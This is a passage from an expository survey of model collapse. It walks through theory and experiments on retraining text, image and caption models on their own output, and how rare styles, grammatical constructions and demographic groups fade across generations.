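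Dohmatob and colleagues use "synthetic" for any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. By that definition, human writing in a standard language could count as synthetic for a model tested on a dialect.

In one model of training on mixed human and synthetic data, giving synthetic examples a lower weight does not remove the problem. As the corpus grows, the best weight for them approaches zero, which amounts to discarding them. Repeatedly using human data to generate better synthetic data restores the scaling law, but still gives worse results than training on the human data alone.

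### One style under both regimes

This example compares the effect of a permanent bias under replacement and accumulation. A style accounts for 1,000 of 1,000,000 human documents, or 0.1%. Each round generates 1,000,000 synthetic documents, which contain the style at half its share in the current corpus. The new documents form the entire next corpus under replacement, but are added to all earlier documents under accumulation.

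| Round | Replacement: documents | Replacement: share | Accumulation: human + synthetic documents | Accumulation: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 + 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 500 | 0.05% | 1,000 + 500 | 0.075% |
| 3 | 125 | 0.0125% | 1,000 + 1,188 | 0.055% |
| 9 | 2 | 0.0002% | 1,000 + 2,524 | 0.035% |

After nine rounds of replacement, two documents in the style are left, both synthetic, and they could easily disappear by chance in the next round. Under accumulation, the style's share has fallen by about two thirds, but all 1,000 human documents remain and the total number of documents in the style has more than tripled.

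Under accumulation, the share keeps falling for as long as the models keep halving it, whereas the error in the regression example levelled off. But the decline slows, with each further halving taking about four times as many rounds as the one before. After 99 rounds the share is about 0.011%. In practice, a style that would otherwise be lost within a decade may decline so gradually that people hardly notice.

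After nine rounds, 72% of the documents in the style are imitations. If the imitations all share some mistake, a model that learns what the style's name means from these documents will mostly learn the mistake.

### When share matters and when count does

The number of human documents matters most when a style has a context of its own, such as the words of a small language or a request that names a particular song. The model can learn what follows in such a context from the examples that contain it, and nine million documents about other things interfere little. The lookup model of Dohmatob and colleagues is the extreme case, since a single example is enough, however small its share of the data. Surviving human documents also keep the loss reversible, because somebody can find them later and train on them again, which is hard to do with two AI-generated imitations.

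A style's share of the corpus matters when the model has to choose between alternatives. Someone who asks for a document without naming a style would get this style about once in 2,800 requests instead of once in 1,000, assuming the model copies its corpus faithfully. A dialect and a standard language compete in the same way when they use the same opening words but continue differently. The model learns the proportions of the two continuations, so adding standard text changes them even if no dialect text disappears. Dohmatob and colleagues acknowledge that their full recovery result fails when answers are probabilistic, because the difference between synthetic and human data then leaves a lasting error.

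The share of human documents in an archive can also determine how many of them a model sees. A company may be unable to afford training on all ten million documents and instead draw one million at random. The sample would contain about 350 documents in the style, only 100 of them human, though the archive still has all 1,000 human documents. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this kind of sampling perhaps more realistic than full accumulation. They report that average test loss appears to stabilize under it, but they knew of no theory for the case.

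### What fresh human data add

People also keep making new work, so a lost item can return. This could happen with the genre that has 5 songs in the company's corpus of 10,000. If a tenth of each new corpus is new human music, and people still make the genre at its old rate, each new corpus has a 39% chance of containing at least one new human song in that genre.

*From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) analyzes a simple next-word model that is repeatedly retrained on an unlabeled mix of fresh human examples and the latest model's output, with earlier data discarded. When the corpora are large and constant in size, the long-run squared error is about 5.3 times the first model's if 10% of each corpus is human, and 1.3 times if half is. If the corpora keep growing and the human share stays above some fixed minimum, the error goes to zero. Accumulating synthetic data without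 any fresh human data can't improve on the first model, because it adds no new information.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study training that adds fresh human data each round and keeps all earlier data, again without labels. Their data follow a bell curve in one or more dimensions. The estimates converge to the truth if and only if a certain sum grows without limit. Each round adds to this sum the human share of the new batch multiplied by the batch's share of all data so far. With batches of constant size, any constant human share is enough, even 1%. The share can also decline in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of rounds, but a decline in proportion to 1/√t is too fast.

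However, convergence can be extremely slow. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the squared error in the estimated average. At 90% synthetic, Turgeman and Tirer's equations imply that the same improvement takes about 32 times as many rounds. This is partly because old synthetic data accumulate, so each new human document makes up a smaller share of the total. They conclude that detecting and removing synthetic data is still worthwhile in practice.

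If developers can tell the two kinds of data apart, they can do better than simply pooling them. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, work out the best constant weight for the human data when each round has fresh human examples and output from the previous model, but no older data. If k is the number of human examples per synthetic one, the best weight is

w = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2.

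With equal amounts of human and synthetic data, the best weight for the human data is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The long-run error is then 38% lower than with the fresh human data alone. With ten times as much synthetic data as human data, the human examples are 9% of the total but should get 27% of the weight. The error is then 73% lower than with fresh human data alone, compared with 48% lower when every example gets equal weight.

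Synthetic data help here because the company has discarded its older human data, perhaps for privacy reasons, and the previous model still holds some of what it learned from them. A company that kept the originals could use those instead. He and colleagues also set one weight for the whole corpus. The ratio of human to synthetic examples may be much lower for a small style than for English pop, so a weight that suits the average could be far too low for that style.

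The source of the synthetic data also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that learn from one another. A model trained only on synthetic data can remain stable if the model supplying that data gets information only from stable sources. An unstable supplier can degrade the models that learn from it, directly or through other models.

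These hopeful results mostly assume that models copy the human distribution without a permanent bias. Suppose that models keep halving the style's share, as in the worked example, but a fraction h of every new batch is human work that contains the style at its original rate. The share then settles at 2h/(1 + h) of its original value. With 10% human data, the style keeps 18% of its original share. Keeping half requires a third of each batch to be human. If people stop making the style, its share falls towards zero, even if new human work of other kinds is added.

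## Experiments with text and language

Since 2023, researchers have tested these predictions by retraining real language models on text the models generated. The earliest experiments used models that were small even then and are now mostly of historical interest, but later studies copied much of the experimental design.

### The first experiment

Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125M, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They *fine-tuned* it, or trained the already trained model further, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about two million tokens. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. These continuations formed a synthetic collection as large as the original, and they trained the next generation of the model on it.

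Their main measure was *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N).

A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the test loss, so the loss of 1.82 in the experiment with children's stories corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.

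Fine-tuning lowered OPT-125M's perplexity on the Wikipedia text from 115 to 34 (lower is better). In later generations trained only on synthetic text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points but stayed well below 115. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance declined only slightly. The paper that made model collapse famous therefore contains evidence that keeping some human text helps.

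Shumailov and colleagues also used the first fine-tuned model to score how likely it was to produce its successors' text. Over the generations, more of this text became highly predictable, but a small part formed a long tail of errors so odd that the first model would practically never have produced them. By generation 9, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

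Nobody measured whether rare words or topics survived. The text was generated with *beam search*, which made their survival less likely because it follows several possible continuations at once and returns the most probable one, a strong form of sharpening. The prompts made it more likely, since they came from the original articles in every generation.

### Measuring variety in words, meaning and grammar

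Yanzhu Guo and colleagues (2023) asked in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* whether the output also became less varied. They fine-tuned OPT-350M on three English tasks: summarizing news, completing the abstracts of computational linguistics papers, and writing stories. Each of the six generations started from a fresh copy of OPT-350M, and every generation after the first was trained only on the previous one's output.

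The researchers measured variety of wording in several ways. The *type–token ratio* divides the number of different words by the total number of words, so "the cat saw the dog" scores 4/5. Similar ratios exist for sequences of two or three words, and *Self-BLEU* measures how many short sequences each sentence shares with the others. Longer texts repeat more words, so they first cut all texts to the same length.

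To measure variety of meaning, the team used software to turn each sentence into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. They then averaged the distance between all pairs of embeddings. They devised a new measure of grammatical variety on the same principle. A parser draws a tree for each sentence showing which words depend on which, and the score is the average distance between the trees.

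Variety fell consistently over the generations, and according to the published abstract, it fell especially sharply in tasks that demand creativity. A likely reason is that each summary has to follow a particular news article of nearly 400 tokens, which preserves some variety, while a story prompt leaves most of the content up to the model.

These averages can hide a lost style as easily as average test loss can, because a style that makes up 0.1% of the texts appears in only 0.2% of all pairs. The experiment also used full replacement, which Yanzhu Guo and colleagues justified by citing Shumailov's finding that accumulation weakens collapse without preventing it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues published their more favorable results only the following year.

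### Iterated learning

In a later study, *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Dongxin Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) examined which parts of a language disappear and in what order. They took their predictions from research on *iterated learning*. In these experiments, each participant learns a small language from the previous participant's output and then produces examples for the next.

Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of ideal statistical learners ends up with a language that reflects the learners' own expectations, whatever language it started with. Each learner shifts the language slightly towards those expectations, and the shifts accumulate. In 2015, Simon Kirby and colleagues showed that the result also depends on whether the language is used to communicate. A language that only has to be easy to learn loses distinctions, since the easiest language would have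 one word for everything. If people must also make themselves understood, they arrive at a language built from reusable parts.

Dongxin Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral on 50,000 passages of 100 to 300 tokens from a large public text collection. Each fine-tuned model generated 50,000 new passages, the next generation trained only on those, and so on for ten generations. Every generation started from the original pretrained model, so any change had to come through the data. They repeated each run five times.

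The experiment used a sampling temperature of 0.8 and *nucleus sampling*, which at each step excluded the least likely tokens, roughly the last 5% of the probability. Both settings sharpen the output, so the experiment tests drift and sharpening together.

### The order in which constructions disappear

The researchers looked for 50 grammatical constructions in the English output and measured their variety by *entropy*, which is highest when all options are equally common. After ten generations of Llama 2, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its entropy and the most common quarter kept 88%. The parser was less reliable for rare constructions, but correcting for this would raise the 32% to only about 39%.

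They also recorded the last generation in which each construction still had more than half of its original score. These are the most fragile and the most durable constructions, with invented examples:

| Construction | Example | Last generation |
|---|---|---|
| Quotative inversion | "No," said Mary. | 2 |
| Comparative correlative | The more, the merrier. | 3 |
| Rhetorical question | Who could have known? | 3 |
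| Left-dislocation | My brother, he never calls. | 4 |
| Cleft | It was Mary who called. | 4 |
| Ditransitive | Mary gave him a book. | 8 |
| Comparative | Mary is taller. | 8 |
| Passive | The letter was sent. | 9 |
| Copular | Mary is tired. | 10 |
| Simple transitive | Mary read the letter. | 10 |

Most of the fragile constructions do something beyond stating a fact, such as stressing a word or announcing a topic. Dongxin Guo and colleagues suggest that language models are better at grammatical form than at using language for a purpose. But frequency may explain much of the pattern, because constructions with special purposes also tend to be rare. The correlation between a construction's survival and the logarithm of its frequency was 0.73, so frequency accounts for about half of the variation. Either way, a style that depends on such devices, as much oral storytelling does, could become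 bland while remaining grammatical.

Regular verb forms increasingly replaced irregular ones. Their share in the test sets rose from 62% to 87% in English, from 48% to 70% in German and from 71% to 91% in Turkish. "Wrung" became "wringed" by generation 3, while "went" lasted until generation 10, when the output included "He goed to the store". The change to "goed" is surprising because every generation started from a model pretrained on enormous amounts of human text containing "went", and a replication would be useful. A dialect's own past tenses might be as vulnerable as "wrung", but the study did not include any dialects.

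A bias common to all the runs, from the model or the sampling settings, seems to have determined much of what disappeared. If random drift alone had caused the losses, separate runs would have lost different items and grown apart. Instead, the five runs became more alike, and a measure of the differences between them fell from 0.042 to 0.019.

### Tidier language, then poorer language

A language is *compositional* if the meaning of a sentence follows from its parts and how they are combined. To measure this, Dongxin Guo and colleagues scored text on whether sentences with similar meanings also had similar structures. "Ann sold a ring to Bob" and "The farmer sold a horse to his neighbor" are similar in both respects, so pairs like this raise the score. Human text scored about 0.43.

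| Generation (Llama 2) | Score, no filter | Score, quality filter | Different words, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 28,412 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 26,831 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 23,247 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 19,863 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 16,541 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 14,209 |

Without a filter, the language became more systematic for three generations and then much less so. On a separate test of translating unfamiliar sentences into logical formulas, the models' accuracy rose from 34% to 39% and then fell to 21%. The output had already lost 18% of its vocabulary by generation 3, while it still looked tidier, which bears on the objection that repeated training might remove mostly mistakes.

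The initial rise might reflect only the removal of noise from the human text. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the experiment with artificial text that had no irregularities. The score again rose before it fell, but only from 0.52 to 0.54. This rise is smaller than the largest difference between the final scores of the five runs in the main experiment, which was 0.04, so the control is weaker evidence than the paper suggests.

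By generation 10, the 7-billion-parameter model had lost half of its vocabulary. Riis's simple generators had lost slightly more of theirs after 12 generations. The texts differ too much for a close comparison, but the model's size evidently did not prevent this kind of loss.

### Random and quality filters

In two further versions, the team discarded 30% of the generated passages before each round of training. Discarding passages at random made practically no difference, and the final score for compositionality was 0.33. In the other version, a larger Llama 2 model rated every passage for quality, and the team kept the 70% with the highest ratings. The ratings depended on whether the larger model could answer questions from the passage, whether the passage's statements agreed with one another, and whether its content was preserved in a summary. With this filter, the final score was 0.48.

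According to the researchers, the quality filter serves the same role as people's need to communicate. The filter also preserved 80% of the vocabulary, compared with 50% without it, and reduced the decline in irregular English verb forms from 43% to 15%. A judge from a different model family gave nearly the same result for compositionality, so the effect does not seem to depend on a model favoring text from its own family.

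It is less clear whether such a filter would protect rare culture, because the breakdown by rarity covers only the unfiltered runs. A judge that can't answer questions about a passage in an unfamiliar dialect would also give the passage a low rating, even if speakers of the dialect find it clear, and the filter would then remove it.

### Does a flatter word curve mean a lost tail?

Dongxin Guo and colleagues also cite a change in word frequencies as evidence of tail loss, but it does not support that conclusion. By *Zipf's law*, the frequency of the r-th most common word in a text is roughly proportional to r^(−α), where α is close to 1 in ordinary language. Over ten generations of Llama 2, α fell from 1.07 to 0.82, which they interpret as a narrowing of the distribution.

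A lower exponent means a flatter curve, on which common words dominate less. With an exponent of 1.07, the most common word is about 1,600 times as frequent as the thousandth most common. With the last generation's exponent of 0.82, it is only about 290 times as frequent. Combined with the vocabulary sizes, the two curves imply that the entropy of word use rose from about 9.4 to 11.7 bits, because the last generation used its smaller vocabulary more evenly.

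Sharpening word frequencies directly with a temperature of 0.8 would raise the exponent from 1.07 to about 1.34. It is unclear why the exponent fell instead. The tail did shrink, as the halved vocabulary and the losses among rare constructions show. Counting rare items is therefore a more reliable way to monitor a model for tail loss than tracking the exponent, which could move in the wrong direction.

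### A demonstration across languages

Jarvis and colleagues included languages with less online text than English, German and Turkish in a small demonstration with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and had trained mostly on English. They calculated the model's perplexity on sentences in several languages that use the Latin alphabet. It was lower for English and French than for Indonesian and Albanian. When they added sentences generated by GPT-2, the perplexities for all languages fell and began to overlap, with Swedish and Polish shifting the most. They take this as a sign that collapse makes languages more alike and affects low-resource languages first.

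However, they describe only scoring sentences with a pretrained GPT-2, with no retraining. A model tends to give its own output a high probability, so adding that output to human sentences lowers the average perplexity even if neither the model nor those sentences change. Suppose the logarithm of the perplexity averages 6 for human sentences in some language and 3 for generated ones. If a quarter of the mixture is generated, the average falls to 5.25 without any learning or forgetting.

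The high starting values for Albanian and Indonesian mainly show that GPT-2 predicts these languages badly. That may well put them at greater risk, but it does not show that they are lost over generations of models. The size of the mixture is also uncertain, because the caption gives 15,000 original and 5,000 generated sentences while the main text gives 16,000 and 2,000. Jarvis and colleagues call the result preliminary and consider it an open question how collapse would proceed when a model generates text only in a low-resource language.

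### Which texts change most

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic setup that included fresh human data. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters over 20 generations, on English tweets, Reddit posts or opening paragraphs from Wikipedia. After the first generation, they fine-tuned each new model on 4,000 texts drawn from a growing pool, then added a mixture of the model's output and new human texts to that pool.

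In a large collection of tweets, quality and variety of meaning barely changed when one in 16 of the added texts was synthetic. The losses were larger at one in eight and one in four, and leveled off at about one in two. The pattern was different in other collections. Results worsened clearly for one set of Reddit posts and only slightly for another. For the Wikipedia paragraphs, they were worst at intermediate shares of synthetic text.

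To find out why, the researchers divided the data into 800 clusters and tested each one with two different shares of synthetic text. Losses tended to be greater in clusters with more varied wording and smaller in those with higher quality or more varied meaning. Varied wording was the most consistent predictor, though these are correlations. Text from communities with inventive spelling or slang might therefore suffer greater losses, but the study did not examine such communities separately.

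Kovač and colleagues then trained models on all three kinds of text together and prompted them for each kind by name. They found 21 statistically significant links between properties of the human data and later losses, but only three connected properties of one kind of text to losses in another. If styles behave in the same way, adding many synthetic encyclopedia articles would do little harm to the style of a small forum, but adding many human-written ones would not protect it either.

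None of these studies tracked a named dialect or literary genre across generations. Kovač and colleagues came closest with a test on tweets by US senators, in which a larger model rated each tweet's political position. Over the generations, the shares of extreme left-wing and right-wing tweets fell, the share of neutral tweets rose, and the shares of moderate tweets stayed about the same. The extreme tweets may have declined because they were rare, which would be tail loss, or because they are far from a typical model's default tone.

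The direction in which the average position moved depended on the starting point. Moderately left-wing collections moved further left, and moderately right-wing ones crossed to the left. In an older experiment that Jarvis and colleagues cite, GPT-2 came to favor right-leaning media after repeated fine-tuning on a balanced set of US news. The models may therefore matter as much as the data, as iterated learning theory predicts.

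Kovač and colleagues evaluated generated texts for quality and variety of meaning in samples of 250. A style that made up 0.1% of texts would usually be absent from such a sample, even if the model reproduced it faithfully.

### Splitting the data among several models

If each model pulls language towards its own bias, using several different models might preserve more than one bias. Hodel and West (2025) tested this in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* with up to 16 copies of OPT-125M. They divided 0.8 million tokens of Wikipedia text equally among the copies. After each round, they pooled and shuffled the output, then divided it again for the next round without adding human text. They did the same with GPT-2 and compared the groups by their average perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text.

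A single model did best at first but soon deteriorated. Groups of four models did best on average over ten rounds, while groups of 16 started badly and improved. When Hodel and West used OPT-350M instead, groups of 16 did best over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the synthetic text with original text in each round reduced perplexity but hardly changed the best number of models.

They propose two reasons for the benefit. In a large group, each model trains on less synthetic text, which helps once that text has become harmful. The other models' output may also contain information that a model's own output lacks. The main experiment varied the amount of data and the number of models together, and in follow-up tests neither fully explained the result on its own.

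Lower perplexity does not necessarily mean that rare items survive. Splitting the data among models barely helps an item that appears only once, because only one model receives it. Even if that model copies proportions perfectly, random drift gives it about a 37% chance of leaving the item out, whether it has all of the text or a sixteenth of it.

Hodel and West compare their setup to an internet with separate models for different communities. But their models started with random portions of the same Wikipedia text, and the shuffling mixed everything again after every round. The situation would be very different for a model that trained on one dialect and kept receiving human text in it.

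### From small models to current systems

| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Text per generation | Human text after the first generation | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | 125 million | about 2 million tokens | none, or 10% of the original | 9 |
| Yanzhu Guo and colleagues | 350 million | up to about 307,000 summaries | none | 6 |
| Dongxin Guo and colleagues | 7 billion | 50,000 passages | none | 10 |
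| Kovač and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 4,000 texts | earlier texts kept, new ones added | 20 |
| Hodel and West | 355 million | 0.8 to 2.1 million tokens | none, or 10% of each batch | 10 to 20 |

Even the 50,000 passages in the experiment with Llama 2 and Mistral contain only about 10 million tokens. Llama 3's training corpus was about 1.5 million times as large. At the same rate of use, a construction that occurs once in the experiment would occur about 1.5 million times there and would almost never disappear by chance. Any losses caused by the experiments' small samples are therefore weak evidence about current systems.

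Losses from bias are more likely to carry over, because a larger corpus does not prevent them. The generation settings were one source of bias. Beam search favors probable text, and nucleus sampling excludes improbable tokens. Kovač and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5 but excluded every token less than a fifth as probable as the most likely one. When Hodel and West sampled at a temperature of 1, they allowed only the 50 most likely tokens at each step. These four studies show what happens when models train on sharpened text, meaning text skewed toward probable wording. Much of the AI text online is probably sharpened too, but the rate of loss depends on the settings and on what users ask for and publish.

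Larger models may not solve the problem. In Hodel and West's single-model runs, OPT-350M predicted Wikipedia better than OPT-125M at first, but deteriorated more later. But Hodel and West expect current systems to have trillions of parameters, and comparing two tiny models provides only weak evidence about systems that large.

In all these experiments, the models had learned from a large amount of human text before the recycling began, and in most of them each generation started again from that original model. A new model that a company trains from scratch learns only from the company's corpus. The experiments therefore show how recycled text changes what a model tends to write better than they show whether a model would permanently lose an ability. A model that had begun to generate "wringed" might still have produced "wrung" if asked for the standard past tense.

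A more direct test would mix a known number of passages in a dialect into a large corpus in the standard language. Researchers would keep the human text, as companies can, and add each model generation's output to it. They would count the dialect's distinctive words and constructions in every generation, both in unprompted output and in responses to requests for the dialect by name.

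## Experiments with images and music

Researchers who study image models usually work with faces or handwritten digits, and compare whole collections of generated and real images. They do this because images have no parts that can be counted like the words and constructions that survive in a text.

### Precision and recall

A pretrained network turns each image into an embedding, so that similar images lie close together. *Precision*, the share of generated images that lie close to a real one, is used as a measure of quality. *Recall*, the share of real images that lie close to a generated one, measures how much of the real variety the model covers.

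Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, define "close" by drawing a sphere around each real image, extending to its fifth-nearest real neighbor. A generated image counts towards precision if it falls inside any sphere. For recall, they draw the spheres around the generated images and count the real images inside. A third score, the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), compares the averages and spreads of the two collections. It rises when either quality or variety falls, so it can't distinguish between the two.

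Suppose 950 of 1,000 real photographs show bare heads and 50 show hats. One model generates both kinds, but a tenth of its images are flawed, so its precision is about 90% and its recall is close to 100%. Another model generates only bare heads, all of them flawless. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 95%, and most people who looked at a few samples would prefer it. Successive models can therefore seem to improve while each covers less of the variety in the real photographs.

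Recall, like average test loss, changes little when a model loses very rare material. It can even count real faces with hats as covered when the model has nearly stopped generating them. If the model generates only five faces with hats among thousands, the fifth-nearest neighbor of each is a face without a hat. The sphere around each of the five is then very large and may contain most of the real faces with hats.

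### Three kinds of loop

Alemohammad and colleagues' paper first circulated in 2023, and its models are small by current standards. For faces, they used StyleGAN2, an image generator from 2020, and 70,000 photographs shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. For digits, they used 60,000 handwritten examples and a *diffusion model*, which turns random noise into an image step by step. They trained every generation from scratch and compared three ways of supplying the data:

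| Loop | Training data after the first generation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | Only output from earlier models | Quality or coverage falls within a few generations |
| Fixed real data | The original images plus synthetic ones | The same decline, but slower |
| Fresh real data | New real images plus the previous model's output | The error settles at a constant level |

In the fully synthetic loop, a cross-hatched pattern in the StyleGAN2 faces grew stronger with each generation, and the damage was obvious by the fifth. Precision and recall both fell. The generated digits were illegible by the tenth generation.

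Alemohammad and colleagues then added selection. People who publish AI images tend to pick the good ones, and generators have settings with a similar effect. In diffusion models the setting is *guidance*, which makes an image match its label or prompt more closely but reduces variety. Such selection is a form of sharpening. The researchers put all these settings on one scale, λ, where 1 means no selection and 0 means that the model produces only its most typical images. At λ = 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits, precision was higher than without selection, but recall fell faster.

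The digits are the closest equivalent in these experiments to a genre that users request by name, because the model received a label specifying which digit to draw. After ten generations with a λ of 0.8, the labels had preserved the categories, and the model still drew legible digits. But the variety of handwriting within each category had disappeared. The model produced little more than a single set of ten shapes, and recall was zero.

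For a bell curve, selection multiplies the expected variance by λ in each generation, so with a λ of 0.8 only about 11% is left after ten generations, however large the samples are.

### Keeping the original images

The results from the loop with fixed real data seem to conflict with the case for accumulation. Alemohammad and colleagues kept all 70,000 photographs and added 70,000 generated faces in each generation. FID still rose, and precision and recall still fell, though more slowly than in the fully synthetic loop. They concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found a slow rise in error for faces, but they drew the opposite conclusion, based on their proof that the error stops growing in regression.

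The face experiment covers only about six generations, too few to show whether a slow rise would continue indefinitely or level off. By the sixth generation, the photographs made up only one-sixth of the training data. In the digit experiment, where the human share stayed at half, recall remained above 0.85 even with the strongest selection.

Later work softened the conclusion. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) summarizes a finding by Quentin Bertrand and colleagues that such loops need not collapse if the synthetic share is low enough. SIMS, a training method introduced in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), fully prevented the decline in that paper's tests with fixed real data. These results concern overall quality and variety, so they don't show what happens to an item that appears in a handful of images.

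When Alemohammad and colleagues trained each generation on 2,000 new real images of digits and 2,000 generated ones, the error converged to the same level whether the first model had learned from 2,000 images or 3,000, so the first model had no lasting effect. In simulations with normal distributions, a modest amount of synthetic data even helped, but too much did harm, and stronger selection of synthetic samples lowered the amount that the models could tolerate. When only 10% of the data were real, even mild selection meant that enlarging the corpus eventually stopped improving the model.

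Including a style in the first training corpus does not give it lasting protection. If the style exists only in old recordings, as much of the seperewa repertoire does, someone has to keep adding those recordings to later training data.

### Retraining Stable Diffusion on its own faces

Bohacek and Farid (2023), in *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image generator in public use. They chose 900 real photographs, 30 from each of 30 groups defined by gender, race and age, and had the model generate a new face from each. They retrained the model on these 900 faces, generated 900 more with the retrained version, and continued for five rounds. In other runs, generated faces made up half, a quarter, a tenth or 3.3% (one of the 30 faces in each group) of the training images.

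After a small improvement in the first round, every mixture led to badly distorted faces by the fifth, including the one with 3.3% generated images. Retraining on real photographs alone did no damage, so the generated images caused the distortion. Bohacek and Farid matched the colors of the generated faces to real ones in one run and replaced the visibly botched faces in another, but neither step slowed the collapse. The damage also spread to unrelated prompts. A model retrained on a mixture with 25% generated faces often put the same odd textures into pictures of skateboarders and scuba divers.

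Bohacek and Farid then tried to repair that model with five rounds of training on real photographs. FID returned to its original level, but some faces still had visible defects. The *CLIP score*, which measures how well an image fits its caption, averaged 27.3 after the repair and 35.1 for the original model. They describe this score as almost recovered, which seems to overstate the improvement.

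The result at 3.3% is alarming if it holds generally, but there are reasons to doubt that it does. The training sets were tiny, and each round apparently continued from the already damaged model, so errors could build up in the model as well as in the data. A company that trains a new model from scratch avoids the build-up in the model. Bohacek and Farid left open whether other image generators would behave the same way. They also mention an earlier study by Ryuichiro Hataya and colleagues, in which image quality suffered relatively little but variety declined.

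The experiment also can't show whether a small group's faces would have disappeared first, because all 30 groups had equal numbers of images and the prompts named each group. Faces did become more alike, especially when more than a tenth of the training images were synthetic.

### When a group disappears from the output

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of image generators, each on its predecessor's output. To track groups, they used classifiers to label the class and group of 1,000 generated images per generation. Two of their datasets contained digits, which they had colored to create artificial groups, and two contained faces.

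In the chain trained on CelebA, the set of celebrity faces that Gerstgrasser and colleagues also used, the smaller of the two gender groups fell to 0% of the output in under ten generations. This is probably not the loss of a tail, because men and women each make up well over a third of CelebA and chance removes groups of that size very slowly. With 10,000 images per generation, drift would typically move a 40% share by about 1.5 percentage points in nine generations. The generators must have had a strong bias towards the larger group, and such a bias would presumably be at least as dangerous for a group that started small.

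The 0% figure also depends on how a classifier labeled deteriorating images. Wyllie and colleagues consider the CelebA chain to have collapsed between the first and fifth generations, meaning that its images became useless for training a classifier. After that, a gender label may be a poor guide to what a person would see in the image.

It was hard to predict which color group would dominate. In one dataset, the colored digits converged on a shape like an 8, and both color groups survived. In the other dataset, the digits came to resemble a 3, and the larger group dominated. FairFace is a collection of face photographs with seven racial categories in fairly equal numbers. Despite this balance, the first generator, trained only on real photographs, produced too few faces from the six non-white categories even before any recursive training.

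A developer who checks each model only against the previous one would miss such losses. When each classifier in a chain learned from its predecessor's labels, accuracy for the colored digits fell by 10 to 15 percentage points on the original data over 40 generations, but stayed near 100% when measured against the predecessor's labels.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) similarly found that when language models were retrained on synthetic biographies, gaps between demographic groups widened well before the usual signs of collapse appeared, even while perplexity improved.

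### Corrective sampling and its limits

Wyllie and colleagues tried to counteract the losses with a procedure called STAR ("stratified algorithmic reparation"), which changes the mix of examples in each small batch a model trains on. Suppose a batch holds 100 images in four categories, one for each combination of two classes and two groups. STAR takes 125 candidates, labels them with classifiers, and selects up to 25 from each category. If a category has too few candidates, STAR fills the remaining places with images chosen at random from the rest of the pool.

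STAR's effect is limited because it has only 25 extra candidates to choose from. If a category makes up 5% of the previous model's output, the 125 candidates contain about six examples, so its share of the batch rises only from 5% to about 6%. In general, choosing from 125 candidates can raise a rare category's share by at most a quarter in each generation. If the generators halved a style's share each time, as in the earlier example of 1,000 documents, STAR would slow the decline but not stop it. Holding the share steady would take 200 candidates per batch of 100. If the model's output contains no examples of a category, generating more candidates from that model will not help.

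Applying STAR to the generators better preserved the balance of classes and groups in all four datasets, but it reduced accuracy somewhat for CelebA and one set of digits. It could not preserve the smallest groups in FairFace because the generators produced too few examples of them to select. Wyllie and colleagues also warn that oversampling may backfire, because the few surviving examples of a minority are reused more often than others and so pass through more rounds of copying errors. Training on data that was half real slowed the collapse considerably.

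STAR needs a classifier that recognizes the group in question. Classifiers for gender in celebrity photographs are easy to find, but someone would first have to build one from human-made examples for a song tradition with only a few dozen recordings.

### Captions and images in a loop

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, studied an image-caption loop without training either model. Stable Diffusion XL generated an image from a text prompt, and LLaVA, a model that describes images, captioned it in at most 50 words. Each caption became the next prompt, for 100 rounds. They started from 100 deliberately varied scene descriptions and ran each at seven temperatures, for a total of 700 runs.

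One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents during a military crisis, passed through people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals or city streets at night, which the researchers call "visual elevator music". Higher temperatures made the captions vary more from one round to the next but led to much the same scenes. Runs with 16 other pairings of image and caption models, including variants of the original ones, also ended in clusters of similar images.

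Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 final captions into 12 groups, and the number 12 has become the study's best-known finding. But it mainly reflects how coarsely the method divided the captions, rather than how many motifs they contained. The same method found roughly 15 to 20 groups for most individual temperatures, and pooling the runs cannot remove a motif that was already there. The drift towards stock scenes is visible in the images however the captions are grouped.

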